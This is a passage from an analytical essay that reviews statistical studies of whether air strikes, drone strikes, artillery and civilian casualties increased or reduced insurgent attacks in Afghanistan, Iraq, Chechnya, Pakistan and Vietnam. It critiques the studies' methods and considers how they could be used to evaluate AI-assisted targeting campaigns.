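That estimate is right only if the wind changes the number of strikes, is unrelated to other causes of violence, and affects attacks only through the strikes. Small violations matter a lot because the formula divides by a small number. If windy weather also prevents 0.1 attacks by keeping crowds indoors, only the other 0.1 comes from the reduction in strikes, and the true effect is 2.5 rather than five. The estimate also applies only to strikes that the weather could have stopped, so it excludes a strike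 on a leader that would go ahead in any conditions.

### Civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq

Condra and colleagues used both of the first two methods in Afghanistan. They studied the effect of civilian casualties, which is narrower than the effect of strikes, and relied on the fact that who gets hurt depends largely on luck. A commander decides to attack a compound, but whether a child is crossing the yard at that moment is mostly chance. To check this, they measured how well the district, the month and recent fighting predicted attacks and civilian casualties. These factors predicted attacks well but civilian casualties hardly at all.

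Their data cover January 2009 to March 2010, with 24,937 incidents of combat and 4,077 civilian casualties, most of them caused by insurgents. They divided the period into fortnights and matched district-fortnights that had similar levels and trends of violence, the same ethnic make-up and the same season. Within each matched group, they checked whether those with more casualties had more attacks later.

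Where the international forces had caused the casualties, attacks rose over the next six weeks, peaked at about 14 weeks and stayed higher for up to six months. The increase came almost entirely from Pashtun areas. Casualties caused by insurgents had no clear effect. The researchers ran a placebo test, which checks whether next fortnight's casualties predict this fortnight's attacks. They shouldn't, since an effect can't come before its cause. The result for international forces passed this test once the model allowed for recent trends, but the result for insurgents failed it, so only the first deserves much trust.

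The size of the effect is far less certain than its direction. Condra and colleagues estimate in their abstract and conclusion that a typical incident, which killed or injured two civilians, led to one extra attack over six weeks in a district of average size, but their introduction gives six extra attacks. Neither number follows easily from their matching estimate of 0.03 extra attacks per 1,000 residents for each casualty per 1,000 residents. Both rates are per 1,000, so the population cancels out, and two casualties should lead to about 0.06 extra attacks, or 0.18 if the rate applies to each fortnight separately. Their regressions give an effect of similar size, about one extra roadside-bomb attack over two months for every ten casualties. The study is reasonable evidence that harming civilians led to more attacks, but it would be a mistake to multiply "one attack per incident" by the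 number of incidents in another war.

Another reason for caution in applying the study to AI targeting is that it is mostly about gunfire, shelling and convoys. Air strikes accounted for only about 6% of the casualties, fewer than road accidents.

Condra and colleagues repeated the analysis for Iraq, using two-week periods from February 2004 to December 2008, and found no such response. If anything, the matched comparison suggested fewer attacks after Coalition forces killed civilians, but the matched districts had not been very similar beforehand.

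Two of the same researchers did find a response in Iraq when they looked week by week. Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, used five years of data from 104 districts and began with the change from one week to the next:

change in attacks this week = β × (change in civilians killed last week) + other terms

Here β is the number they wanted to estimate. Looking at changes removes the effect of anything about a district that stays fixed, such as long-standing hostility to the Coalition. As in Afghanistan, they relied on the role of chance in who dies. The correlation from one week to the next was 0.95 for the number of attacks in a district, but only 0.04 for the number of civilians killed by the Coalition.

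They found more attacks after Coalition forces killed civilians and fewer after insurgents did. With matching, a typical Coalition incident, which killed two civilians, led to about 0.9 extra attacks in an average district the following week. The usual level was about six a week, excluding attacks aimed at civilians or rival groups. The effect lasted two to five weeks. Attacks that neighbours could have warned about, such as roadside bombs, increased, but rocket and mortar fire from a distance did not, as one would expect if people had stopped passing on information.

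The size of the effect again depends heavily on the method. The matching estimate is 0.16 extra attacks per 100,000 residents for each death. The week-to-week regression gives 0.0027, about a sixtieth as much, which would mean 0.015 extra attacks after a typical incident. Condra and Shapiro note that the two methods use different samples and needn't agree exactly, but a sixtyfold gap is hard to dismiss. The results by area are also confusing. According to the abstract, Coalition killings produced no reaction in districts with a mixed population, but both the regression and the matching show one.

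The two Iraq results conflict partly because a rise that fades within weeks is easier to see in weekly data. The choice of model also matters. Condra and colleagues mention in a footnote that the weekly study's results reappear in fortnightly data, though less precisely, if one keeps the weekly study's model.

### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall's study of Chechnya is the best-known evidence on the other side. He examined 159 Russian artillery strikes on or near inhabited places between 2000 and 2005. The strikes killed at least 265 people and wounded 368.

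Most of the shelling, 71%, came from a base at Shali, where gunners practised what Russian doctrine calls "disturbing fire". They shelled at random times, for varying durations, without evidence that any enemy was present, in order to make movement dangerous. The other 29% came from the base at Khankala, largely because of accidents and drunkenness, for which Russian prosecutors charged some soldiers. (The locations of the bases were officially secret. Lyall found them by drawing a 30-kilometre circle, the range of the guns, around each place hit and checking satellite images where the circles overlapped.)

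Confounding is much less of a worry if drunk soldiers and a random schedule decide where shells land, but Lyall still matched 73 shelled settlements with 74 others within range of the guns, based on population, poverty, altitude, nearby Russian garrisons, the local rebel commander and earlier fighting. He then counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike and calculated the difference-in-differences. Attacks in shelled settlements fell by 24% relative to the others. Deadlier or more destructive shelling did not bring more attacks either.

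This is strong evidence against the idea that harming civilians always increases violence in the same place. Lyall suggests that villagers may have blamed the insurgents for drawing fire and pressed them to stop, or that the shelling disrupted the insurgents' supplies. But if survivors left to join a group in the mountains, their departure would show up as a fall in attacks near their village. The same artillery also threatened the unshelled villages, so any anger or fear that spread across the whole region wouldn't show up in the comparison. A fall in attacks also wouldn't make it lawful to shell villages at random.

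The shelling in Chechnya was random, which makes the study convincing but also a poor guide to AI targeting. A family whose house a program selected may conclude that somebody chose to kill them, and might react quite differently from a family in Chechnya, who could reasonably think that the shell might have hit anybody.

### Drone strikes in Pakistan

The American drone campaign in Pakistan is closer to AI targeting. Analysts watched people from the air, and the United States sometimes struck unidentified men because their behaviour resembled that of militants, a practice known as signature strikes. Researchers have studied the campaign many times and reached opposite conclusions.

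Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, found that strikes reduced violence. They covered January 2007 to September 2011 in the seven "agencies", or districts, of the tribal areas on the Afghan border, and used a fixed-effects regression:

attacks in an agency in a given week = agency's usual level + that week's general level + β × strikes + error

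They argue that the exact week of a strike depends partly on chance. Clouds can hide a target, the drone overhead may be unarmed, aircraft may be needed in other wars, and the official who must approve the strike may be away. So a strike that happened this week could as easily have happened last week or next.

In weeks with strikes, militants attacked less often and killed fewer people, including fewer tribal elders, whom they often suspected of working with the enemy. Saeed and Spagat estimated that the incidence of attacks fell by around five percentage points. Johnston and Sarbahi found no sign that militants had moved to nearby areas, where violence also fell slightly. They also found no evidence that the effect lasted beyond the week of the strike, and they had no data on recruitment. Their result is therefore evidence of short-term disruption, but it can't establish what happened over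 the following year.

Their assumption is plausible for clouds and office hours, but less so for the militants' own behaviour, because a group that is moving house this week is both easier to hit and less able to attack. The weekly data are also a problem, because a militant attack on Monday and a drone strike on Friday fall in the same week, even though the strike can't have influenced the attack.

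Mahmood and Jetter tried to avoid these problems by using wind. Drones are light, and a typical one can fly in a crosswind of up to 15 knots, about 28 km/h, according to an American tactical guide. In Miran Shah, the main town of North Waziristan, gusts exceeded that limit on almost one day in four. The data cover 4,018 days from 2006 to 2016 and include 420 strikes and 11,461 terrorist attacks across Pakistan.

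An ordinary regression showed essentially no link between strikes and attacks in the following week. When Mahmood and Jetter used wind as an instrument, the same data showed an increase of 4.4 attacks a day. From this they calculated that drone strikes had caused 16% of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan and 2,964 deaths. *Gone with the wind* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2023), the version published in a journal four years later, raised these estimates to "up to 19%" of attacks and more than 3,000 deaths.

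The 16% figure is based on 420 strikes over 4,018 days, or about 0.105 a day. Multiplying that by 4.4 gives 0.46 attacks a day, which is 16% of the daily average of 2.85. But this counts only 4.4 extra attacks per strike. Read literally, the estimate is 4.4 extra attacks on each of seven days, or about 31 per strike. For 420 strikes, that would be about 12,900 attacks, more than the total in the data.

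The calculation makes more sense if the wind design is comparing long calm periods with long windy ones. If one period has one more strike and 4.4 more attacks per day than another, each extra strike goes with 4.4 extra attacks in total. The estimated increase also hardly changed when Mahmood and Jetter looked 15 to 60 days ahead. This suggests a lasting difference between calm and windy years, because a burst of revenge should fade.

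### Could wind affect attacks by another route?

The wind design fails if wind changes the number of attacks in some way that doesn't involve drones. A gale might make it harder to plant a bomb, or it might empty the market that a bomber meant to attack. Pakistani troops might raid militants on days when the drones can't fly. Militants might also travel more on windy days because they know they are safer.

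Mahmood and Jetter tested for this by checking whether wind predicted attacks or Pakistani military operations on the same day. Neither relationship was statistically significant, which they took as support for the design. They also found that drone strikes in Pakistan did not predict attacks in Afghanistan. They would have expected a relationship there if some wider trend were driving both strikes and attacks.

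The same-day test can't exclude a direct effect of wind on attacks as large as the one that Mahmood and Jetter attribute to drones. Each extra km/h of wind went with 0.0021 fewer strikes, so an effect of 4.4 attacks a day per strike implies that it also went with about 0.009 fewer attacks a day in the following week. The whole finding depends on that small difference. In the same-day test, each extra km/h went with 0.005 fewer attacks, with a margin of error from 0.015 fewer to 0.005 more, which includes 0.009 fewer.

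A replication exposed a more serious problem. In *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023) reproduced every result in the published analysis, then made four changes to test the main finding. The finding held when they dropped all the control variables, used different software and let an algorithm choose the controls.

The result did not hold up with year fixed effects, which limit the comparison to days in the same year. Within a given year, wind no longer predicted drone strikes. The F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, fell from 19.4 to 1.1, where researchers normally want at least ten. In 2013 and 2014, windier days even had slightly more strikes. The estimated effect went from 2.9 extra attacks a day to 3.7 fewer, with a plausible range from about 14 fewer to six more.

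The design was appealing because it relied on daily changes in wind, which nobody controls, and there were thousands of days to compare. A comparison between years has only 11 years to work with, and much besides wind differed between them. Barack Obama's government greatly expanded the strikes, which peaked in 2010, and Pakistan's army fought its own campaigns against the militants. Mahmood and Jetter had allowed for a steady trend over time, but neither strikes nor attacks followed one.

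The replication shows that we can't use wind to estimate how drone strikes affected terrorism. It doesn't show that the strikes reduced terrorism or that they had no effect. The 19% figure should not go into any calculation about other strikes, including those that AI helps select.

Saeed and Spagat offer a partial substitute. They used cloud, rain and the closure of a drone base in Pakistan as instruments, and found that these predicted strikes better than wind did. They counted only suicide bombings, from July 2008 to the end of 2016. They estimate that each strike led to at least one suicide bombing in Pakistan within a month, usually within 400 kilometres of the strike, and that strikes caused 27–33% of all suicide bombings in the period. Strikes that killed leaders provoked the largest reactions.

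An estimate of one bombing per strike is more believable than one of 31 attacks. But a base closes only once, so the part of the design that uses the closure compares the years before it with the years after, and is open to the same objection as the use of wind. Cloud and rain could also affect a bomber's plans directly, although Saeed and Spagat argue that suicide bombings don't depend on good weather.

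### Why the studies disagree

It is tempting to count the studies for and against and declare a winner. Most of them, however, estimated different things.

| Study | What they compared | Attacks counted | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condra and colleagues, Afghanistan | More or fewer civilian casualties | Combat with international forces, same district | Six weeks to six months | More attacks |
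| Condra and colleagues, Iraq | More or fewer civilians killed | Attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces, same district | Fortnights, up to two months | No clear change |
| Condra and Shapiro, Iraq | More or fewer civilians killed | Attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces, same district | One to five weeks | More attacks |
| Lyall, Chechnya | Shelled and unshelled villages | Insurgent attacks, same village | 90 days | 24% fewer |
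| Johnston and Sarbahi, Pakistan | Weeks with more or fewer drone strikes | Militant attacks, same agency and nearby | The same week | Fewer attacks |
| Mahmood and Jetter, Pakistan | Calm and windy days | All terrorist attacks, whole country | One week, and up to 60 days | More, until one compares within years |
| Saeed and Spagat, Pakistan | Better and worse flying conditions | Suicide bombings, whole country | One month | More bombings |

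The studies of Afghanistan and Iraq measured the effect of harming more civilians in a military operation. The studies of Pakistan measured the whole effect of a strike, including the effect of killing any fighters. A strike could prevent three attacks by killing a bomb-maker and add one by killing a civilian neighbour. The Pakistan studies would correctly find two fewer attacks, and the Afghan study would correctly find one more.

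Much of the disagreement about Pakistan may arise because the studies covered different areas. Johnston and Sarbahi looked for reactions in the tribal areas and up to 150 kilometres around them, while the two weather studies counted attacks across the country. If a strike leads to one fewer attack in Waziristan and two more in Karachi, the local study would find a decrease, while a national study would find a net increase of one. Johnston and Sarbahi's regression also subtracts each week's general level of violence, so if a strike in one agency angers people equally in all seven, the estimate misses that effect.

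Comparing weeks with and without strikes can miss deterrence. Mir and Moore argue in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* that the drone program greatly reduced violence in Pakistan, mostly because militants feared being targeted. They stopped using phones, travelled less and trusted each other less. Saeed and Spagat report that this fear accounted for 75% of the reduction that Mir and Moore found. Militants would also be afraid in weeks without strikes, so the comparison would miss most of the benefit. A study of single strikes could therefore find that each one provokes attacks even if the program as a whole prevents more attacks than it provokes.

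Another design compares strikes that hit their target with strikes that missed. According to Political Science Now's *Drone strikes targeting terrorist leaders could increase terrorism*, the political scientist Anouk Rigterink collected data on 137 drone strikes aimed at individual leaders and treated whether each hit or missed as essentially random. Groups that lost a leader went on to attack more than groups whose leader survived. This is probably the cleanest comparison in the Pakistani evidence, because the CIA had the same reason to strike in both cases. But both sets of groups were struck, so the comparison measures the added effect of killing the leader and is little help in deciding whether to strike at all.

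The studies also counted attacks for different lengths of time. Johnston and Sarbahi found their reduction in the week of the strike, while the response in Afghanistan peaked after more than three months. Mahmood and Jetter report that another study of Pakistan, by David Jaeger and Zahra Siddique, found that Taliban attacks rose in the first week after a strike and fell in the second, so the direction of the measured effect depends on which week is counted.

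The wars also differed from one another. The Afghan response came from Pashtun districts, and Iraq had far more foreign troops for informers to talk to. An average across Chechnya, Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan would not describe any of those wars, let alone Iran or Gaza.

The methods should carry over to AI targeting, but some will need changes. Snow and other bad weather reduce both the number of flights and the accuracy of image-recognition software, so they could lead to fewer strikes but a larger share of mistakes among them. An estimate that uses weather as an instrument would attribute the combined result to the number of strikes alone. In the Iran war, wind could also ground the drones Iran was attacking with, so weather could affect Iranian attacks directly. Matching may become easier if militaries keep the program's scores and let evaluators compare places that scored alike, much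 as researchers have done with an algorithm that helped choose where to bomb in Vietnam.

Unbombed districts to compare with bombed ones will be harder to find in a campaign as intense as the one in Iran, because the few left untouched are probably those where the targeting program found no targets. Researchers could instead compare heavily and lightly bombed districts, but that would measure the effect of an extra strike during such a campaign, which may be quite different from the effect of a first strike in a quiet area.

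## Tracing effects across space and time, and testing whether civilian harm causes them

Most of the studies described so far use tables with one row for each district in each week, fortnight or month. This works well if a strike affects only the district it hits, and only within the same period, but insurgents can respond in other districts or in later periods.

Say that two neighbouring districts would each have ten attacks in June. A strike on the first leads the group to move three of its planned attacks into the second, so the first has seven attacks and the second has 13. A researcher who uses the second district as the comparison finds six fewer attacks:

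(7 − 10) − (13 − 10) = −6

In fact attacks fell by three in the struck district, and the total for the two districts didn't change. Researchers call a strike's effects in other places spillover, and here spillover doubled the apparent success. They call a strike's effects at later times carryover, which causes a similar problem with dates. If a strike on 28 May provokes five attacks on 5 June, a monthly table counts those attacks in June, a month that had no strikes.

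Estimates of the effects of strikes can change greatly when a model allows violence to persist from week to week and spread between districts. *A Scalable MCEM Estimator for Spatio-Temporal Autoregressive Models* (2018) relates air strikes in Syrian districts to violence involving Islamic State in the following week. In a simple model, 1% more air strikes was associated with 1.86% more battles. The figure fell to 0.18% in a model that allowed for persistence and spread, probably because the simple estimate included fighting that was already under way. More strikes in one district also predicted more violence against civilians in the other districts, with an increase about a fifth as large as in the district itself. These results are predictive and don't show that the strikes caused the violence.

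One remedy is to look for effects further from each strike. Johnston and Sarbahi searched around Pakistan's tribal areas in 25-kilometre steps, and *Matched wake analysis* introduced a method for trying windows of different sizes in space and time around each event. But the researcher still has to set an outer limit. *Causal inference with spatio-temporal data* (Papadogeorgou, Imai and colleagues, 2022) found signs that bombing in Iraq had moved attacks up to 400 km, from Baghdad towards Mosul, which is further than most researchers would have looked.

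### Reweighting a series of maps

Papadogeorgou and colleagues treat each day as a map of the whole country, with a point for every air strike and every insurgent attack. They estimate how many attacks would have followed a different pattern of strikes over the previous few days, such as six a day instead of one. They don't try to link particular attacks to particular strikes.

The researchers first model where strikes fall, using data recorded before each day began, including recent attacks and strikes, population, aid spending and the distance to roads and cities. They use the model to calculate how likely each day's actual pattern of strikes was. Then they specify the hypothetical pattern. For Iraq, they took the geographical distribution of strikes in 2006 and scaled it to between one and six strikes a day.

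Then they give more weight to the days that look like the imagined pattern and less to the days that don't. For a pattern lasting L days, the weight is

weight = (f₁ ÷ e₁) × (f₂ ÷ e₂) × … × (f_L ÷ e_L)

Here e₁ is the estimated probability density of the actual strikes on the first day, and f₁ is the density of those same strikes under the imagined pattern. (These are densities rather than probabilities because the chance of a bomb landing on any exact point is zero.) If Monday's strikes were 1.5 times as likely under the imagined pattern as under the real one, and Tuesday's were 0.8 times as likely, the weight for the two days is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so the attacks that followed count slightly more than they would without weighting.

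With four such two-day stretches, also invented, the calculation looks like this:

| Stretch | Weight | Attacks that followed | Weight × attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 15 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Total | 4.0 | 45 | 52.0 |

The plain average is 45 ÷ 4 = 11.25 attacks. The weighted average is 52 ÷ 4 = 13, which estimates how many attacks the imagined pattern would have led to. Repeating the calculation for a second imagined pattern and subtracting one result from the other gives the effect of switching between them.

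The attacks can be anywhere on the map, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how far an effect travels. The same weights work for any region, so the researcher can count attacks in Baghdad alone and then in the whole country to see whether attacks moved elsewhere.

This approach leaves a small sample because districts no longer count as separate cases. All the information comes from changes over time, and 499 days contain only about 35 separate fortnights. Multiplying ratios also makes the weights unstable. A ratio of 1.5 on each of fourteen days produces a weight of about 292, while a ratio of 0.8 produces one of about 0.04, so a few unusual fortnights can dominate the result. In simulations, Papadogeorgou and colleagues found that dividing by the total weight, as in the table, reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

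### What has to be true

The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that once the model includes the recorded history, nothing else influences both the day's strikes and later attacks. The second is that the imagined pattern of strikes is close enough to patterns that occurred, because weighting cannot recover information about a kind of day that never happened.

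The first assumption is hard to accept for Iraq. Papadogeorgou and colleagues report that the vast majority of the strikes were close air support for American troops under attack, and that only about 5% were planned in advance against important targets. Yet the analysis assumes that a day's insurgent attacks don't affect the same day's air strikes. If troops began a two-week offensive, they would meet more resistance and call in more aircraft throughout it, and the strikes would seem to cause attacks that the offensive had caused. The model accounts for earlier attacks and for the 2007 "surge" of American troops, but it doesn't include the army's plans for the following week.

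Papadogeorgou and colleagues also calculated how wrong the model of strikes could be before their findings might disappear. If the estimated density of the day's strikes was off by more than a factor of 1.12, or about 12%, the true effect could have been zero. They point out that errors are hard to avoid when strikes are sparse, and their calculation is deliberately cautious. Still, military decisions would be very hard to model to within 12%.

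### More strikes and more attacks in Iraq

The 2022 analysis covers February 2007 to July 2008, when the US military recorded 68,573 insurgent attacks, or about 137 a day. Raising the number of strikes for one or three days made no substantial difference to the number of attacks. Raising it for a week or a month led to more attacks, mostly around Baghdad and along the roads to Mosul. Concentrating the strikes on Baghdad for a month, without adding any, seemed to reduce attacks there and increase them around Mosul.

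Mukaigawara and colleagues returned to the same 499 days with a fuller set of strikes and a measure of civilian harm. They estimated the effect of going from one strike a day to between two and six, and of moving strikes towards small and medium-sized cities that had no US base. They plot their 95% intervals without printing the end points, but they do report which ones exclude zero:

| Imagined change | Attacks counted | Estimate | Where the 95% interval excludes zero |
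|---|---|---|---|
| From one strike a day to 2–6, for 7–14 days | Small-arms fire | About 7.5 to 26 more a day | 3–6 strikes a day, for 9–14 days |
| The same | Roadside bombs | More | 3–6 strikes a day, by day 14 |
| Five strikes a day, moved towards cities without US bases | Both | Slightly fewer | Nowhere |

The range of 7.5 to 26 therefore includes some results that were not statistically significant, such as those for two strikes a day. The figures are also daily rates after a period of heavier bombing, so dividing them by the number of extra strikes would not give the effect of one strike.

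One strike a day was far below the real rate. The log has 3,159 strikes, an average of 6.3 a day, while the 2022 paper counted 2,246 for the same period, an average of 4.5. The comparison is therefore between roughly the real campaign and a hypothetical lull, and the estimate for the lull relies heavily on the fortnights with the fewest strikes. If those fortnights were also calmer on the ground for reasons not included in the model, the comparison will overstate the effect of bombing.

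Mukaigawara and colleagues interpret the timing as a delay of about a week while insurgents plan their response. But the horizontal axis of their chart is the number of days with extra strikes, so the bombing has also accumulated by the time the increase in attacks appears. At five extra strikes a day, three days add 15 strikes and ten days add 50. Attacks could start rising immediately, but the increase might be large enough to detect only after a week.

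The 2022 paper has a better test of delay, because Papadogeorgou and colleagues also varied the number of strikes on a single past day in their analysis, while keeping the following days at one strike each. In Baghdad, extra strikes were associated with fewer attacks three days later and more attacks seven days later. That pattern fits a short disruption followed by retaliation.

### Revenge or resolve

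Mukaigawara and colleagues attribute the increase more to commanders showing resolve than to mourners seeking revenge. They expect revenge attacks to follow civilian harm and occur near the bombed place, while attacks meant to show resolve can occur wherever the group can reach American troops.

The places where attacks increased do fit the resolve explanation. About 70% of the rise in small-arms attacks occurred within 10 km of major roads, where American patrols travelled, and the rise was larger in areas with US bases. However, insurgents in Iraq mostly attacked convoys on roads anyway, so an increase from any cause might have looked similar. The troops also compiled the attack log, and they would record a larger share of the attacks around their own bases.

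A further result, that heavily mechanised units drew more roadside bombs, depends on an odd piece of coding. The measure is soldiers per armoured vehicle, so a low number means many vehicles. For districts and weeks with no troop data the researchers entered zero, which puts places with no known troops at the heavily mechanised end of the scale. The finding about bases doesn't have this problem. (The same approach can test other local conditions, as Zhou, Imai and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Spatio-Temporal Causal Inference*, did with economic aid.)

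### The mediation test

Mediation is the part of an effect that runs through an intermediate step. Suppose a strike on a house leads to four extra attacks, and the same strike would have led to three if it had harmed no civilians. Then one of the four attacks ran through civilian harm, which is the indirect effect, and the other three are the direct effect:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

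Mukaigawara and colleagues estimated the indirect effect by keeping the number of strikes the same and changing how often they hit civilian structures. They imagined six strikes a day in Iraq, about four of them in the city of Baghdad. They then multiplied the odds of hitting a given kind of target by δ, which they set to 1.5, 2 and 2.5:

new probability = δp ÷ (δp + 1 − p)

If p is 15%, roughly the national share of strikes that hit civilian structures, setting δ to 2.5 raises p to 31%. With four strikes a day in Baghdad, about 1.2 a day would then hit civilian structures instead of 0.6.

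They found no statistically significant effect on small-arms attacks or roadside bombs, at any value of δ, up to ten days after the strikes. The result was the same in Baghdad and across Iraq, and when they used recorded civilian casualties instead of the satellite coding. Mukaigawara and colleagues have also presented separate results for rural and urban Iraq, and the conclusion was the same.

It is not entirely clear whether the test increased or reduced civilian harm. The stated aim was to increase it, but the paper describes hits on civilians becoming less likely, and hits on military targets more likely, as δ rises. If that description is right, the researchers tested the effect of reducing harm. That would be a weaker test, because the starting share of hits on civilians was only 15%, which leaves few to remove.

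### Why the test could miss revenge

The main measure records which structures a bomb hit, but a ruined house may have been empty, as the earlier comparison of imagery with casualty reports showed. In the researchers' presentation, farms and "other buildings" also count as non-civilian, so a strike that kills a farmer in his field is grouped with strikes on fighters. Two coders agreed on 95% of the images, but their agreement doesn't fix either problem. When strikes that harmed civilians are mixed with strikes that did not, a real difference in their effects usually looks smaller.

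The check with casualty records has a different weakness because it relies on the 112 strikes with recorded casualties, which occurred about once every four or five days.

Mediation analysis also assumes that nothing unmeasured influences both whether a strike harms civilians and what insurgents do next. The target's value may influence both, because commanders accept more risk to civilians to kill someone whose death would weaken the group.

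Even without these problems, the expected effect is small. Condra and Shapiro's larger estimate for Iraq was about 0.9 extra attacks in the week after a typical deadly incident. If all of the 0.6 additional hits a day in the invented Baghdad case were as deadly as that typical incident, they would add roughly half an attack a day. Mukaigawara and colleagues plot their indirect effects on a scale of about one attack a day in either direction, so an effect of half an attack could easily be mistaken for zero.

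The same arithmetic helps reconcile the two studies. Going from one strike a day to six adds five strikes, of which about 0.75 would hit civilian structures. At 0.9 attacks each, revenge and lost tip-offs would add about 0.7 attacks a day, compared with a total increase of up to 26. Civilian harm could therefore provoke attacks, as Condra and Shapiro found, and still explain very little of the short-term rise after heavier bombing. *Saving Human Lives* (2014), a survey of what complexity science can offer, includes a matched comparison of events in greater Baghdad that also supports the idea that civilians help the other side after indiscriminate violence.

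The short time window matters most for recruitment, since a test that stops after ten days will miss nearly all new recruits. Condra and colleagues found no clear short-run response in Afghanistan but a rise over six months. In the first two weeks, their result would look like no effect, so it doesn't conflict with the Iraq finding. Mukaigawara and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out that grievances feed violence in the long term.

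The null result makes it unlikely that revenge for damaged homes drove most of the immediate increase, and it suggests that a campaign can provoke retaliation even if its bombs rarely hit civilians. But it is not evidence that harming civilians has no adverse military effects.

### Vietnam and Afghanistan

*Spatiotemporal causal inference with spillover and carryover effects* (Mukaigawara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to two more American wars, in Vietnam and Afghanistan. It found that bombing displaced insurgent violence but did not suppress it. Retaliation came about a week later, around rebel-controlled hamlets in Vietnam and US bases in Afghanistan, and again civilian harm did not mediate it.

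Displacement without suppression is the pattern that district tables handle worst, as in the example of the two neighbouring districts.

The finding also differs a little from those in Iraq, where attacks across the country rose when strikes increased. The Iraqi evidence for displacement comes from the 2022 analysis, in which strikes shifted to Baghdad. The later attempt to shift strikes towards cities without bases produced no significant result. A group's ability to move probably depends on where it has fighters and supplies, so there is no reason to expect the same result in every war.

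The Afghan result fits the resolve explanation better than the Vietnamese one does, because a group trying to show the Americans its strength would probably attack US bases. Retaliation near rebel-held hamlets in Vietnam is consistent with both resolve and revenge. Some theories predict that revenge will be strongest in areas that rebels control, because people there can join them easily.

The six-month rise in Afghanistan could be a separate process, with commanders retaliating first and recruits arriving later. *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention* provides longer-run evidence from Vietnam, where bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. That can be true even if insurgents first reacted to a raid by attacking somewhere else.

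### Attacks that set off other attacks

Insurgent attacks also cause one another. An ambush that succeeds may encourage a second group to try the same, or soldiers may respond with a raid that provokes a bombing. Statisticians describe such events as self-exciting, and the standard model for them, the Hawkes process, has a simple form:

rate of attacks now = background rate + extra rate from recent attacks nearby

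If each attack sets off an average of 0.5 more, one attack leads to 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 including the first. A strike that directly provokes one attack would therefore cause two on average.

*Causal inference for spatiotemporal point processes in the presence of outcome spillover* (Kresin, Clark and colleagues, 2026) combines this model with causal estimation and explains why a common shortcut, controlling for last week's attacks, fails. Researchers reasonably do this because violence persists. But if those attacks came after the strike, they may be part of its effect, and controlling for them removes from the estimate every later attack they set off. It can also create false associations between places, because last week's attacks have several causes. Attacks from before the strike don't raise this problem, and the map method uses only those to model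 where strikes fall.

Kresin and colleagues keep the exact time and place of every event. They treat the events after an intervention as a mixture of events from two hidden processes, one linked to the treatment and one not, and estimate how the two interact. But the researcher has to describe correctly how one event triggers another, which the map method does not require. In their framework, the treatment also starts on one date in fixed areas, so it would suit a new limit on air strikes in some provinces better than bombing that changes every day. They applied it to earthquakes in Oklahoma and the wastewater that companies inject underground, so its performance on war data is still unknown.

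Two other recent methods make different assumptions about spillover. Zhang, Shi and Huang (2026), in *When Treatments Spill Over*, use a neural network to summarise long histories, and tested their method on American counties' COVID-19 policies. It allows direct spillover only between neighbours in a network the researcher draws beforehand. An evaluator could base that network on roads or family ties, but would then miss a recruit three provinces away who saw a video of the strike. *Exhaustive adjustment-set selection and causal effects for distribution-valued outcomes* (2026) presents a method that learns from many separate places and assumes no spillover between them, an assumption the paper itself calls "untenable" for the Iraqi air strikes. None of these methods replaces the map approach for studying strikes, though a model of how attacks trigger each other could help explain its results.

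### Use on AI-assisted campaigns

The map method suits the evaluation of an AI targeting system because it compares patterns of strikes rather than single bombs, and a different decision threshold would produce a different pattern. An evaluator with the program's stored scores could include them in the model of where strikes fall, which would help with the first assumption.

The scores could also make the second assumption harder to meet. If commanders strike everything above a threshold and nothing below it, the data contain no days that resemble a campaign with a lower threshold, and weighting can't create them. The analysis needs some variation in what gets struck, for instance because aircraft are unavailable.

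The estimates from Iraq transfer poorly to AI targeting. Nearly all of those strikes supported troops who were already fighting, whereas systems such as Maven help a headquarters find targets across a country where it may have no troops. An enemy that wanted to show resolve would then have to attack a distant base or a ship. The Iraq studies also compare campaigns of one to six strikes a day, while the US campaign against Iran averaged about 355 a day and lasted 38 days, which is fewer than three separate two-week periods.

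## Measuring recruitment, tip-offs and loyalty

Counting attacks, however carefully an evaluator maps them, can't show whether a strike brought an armed group new members. The number of attacks depends on how many fighters the group has and on how active they are:

attacks = fighters × attacks per fighter

Attacks can fall while a group grows, so the fall in attacks that Johnston and Sarbahi found in Pakistan doesn't rule out that drone strikes increased recruitment. Suppose a group of 100 fighters makes ten attacks a month, or 0.1 per fighter. A strike kills ten members, including its best bomb-maker, and 30 people then join. The group now has 120 members, but the recruits are untrained and the leaders are in hiding, so the rate falls to 0.05 per fighter. The group makes six attacks a month, 40% fewer than before, although it has grown by a fifth. Attacks can also rise while a group shrinks,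 if it sends all its remaining members into a final series of attacks.

### The available measures

Armed groups don't publish membership figures, so researchers rely on substitutes.

| Measure | What it can show | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence estimates of group size | Rough changes in the total | Agencies rarely publish their methods or say who counts as a member |
| Captured personnel files | Who joined, when and from where | They cover only the units whose files somebody captured |
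| Interviews with members or detainees | The reasons people give for joining | They leave out people with the same reasons who stayed at home |
| Direct survey questions | Opinions across a population | People may hide opinions that could get them killed |
| Indirect survey questions | Average support among many respondents | They need large samples and can't reveal one person's view |
| Counts of tip-offs | What people do, week by week | They cover one kind of help, and staff decide which tips count |

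Personnel files would be the best of these for studying strikes, because researchers could compare the date each person joined with the dates of strikes near their home. But the surviving files often cover the wrong people. In 2007 US troops near Sinjar, in Iraq, captured al-Qaeda's records of roughly 700 recruits, but all were foreigners whose homes the Coalition had not bombed. For Vietnam, researchers can at least use American records of which villages had guerrilla squads.

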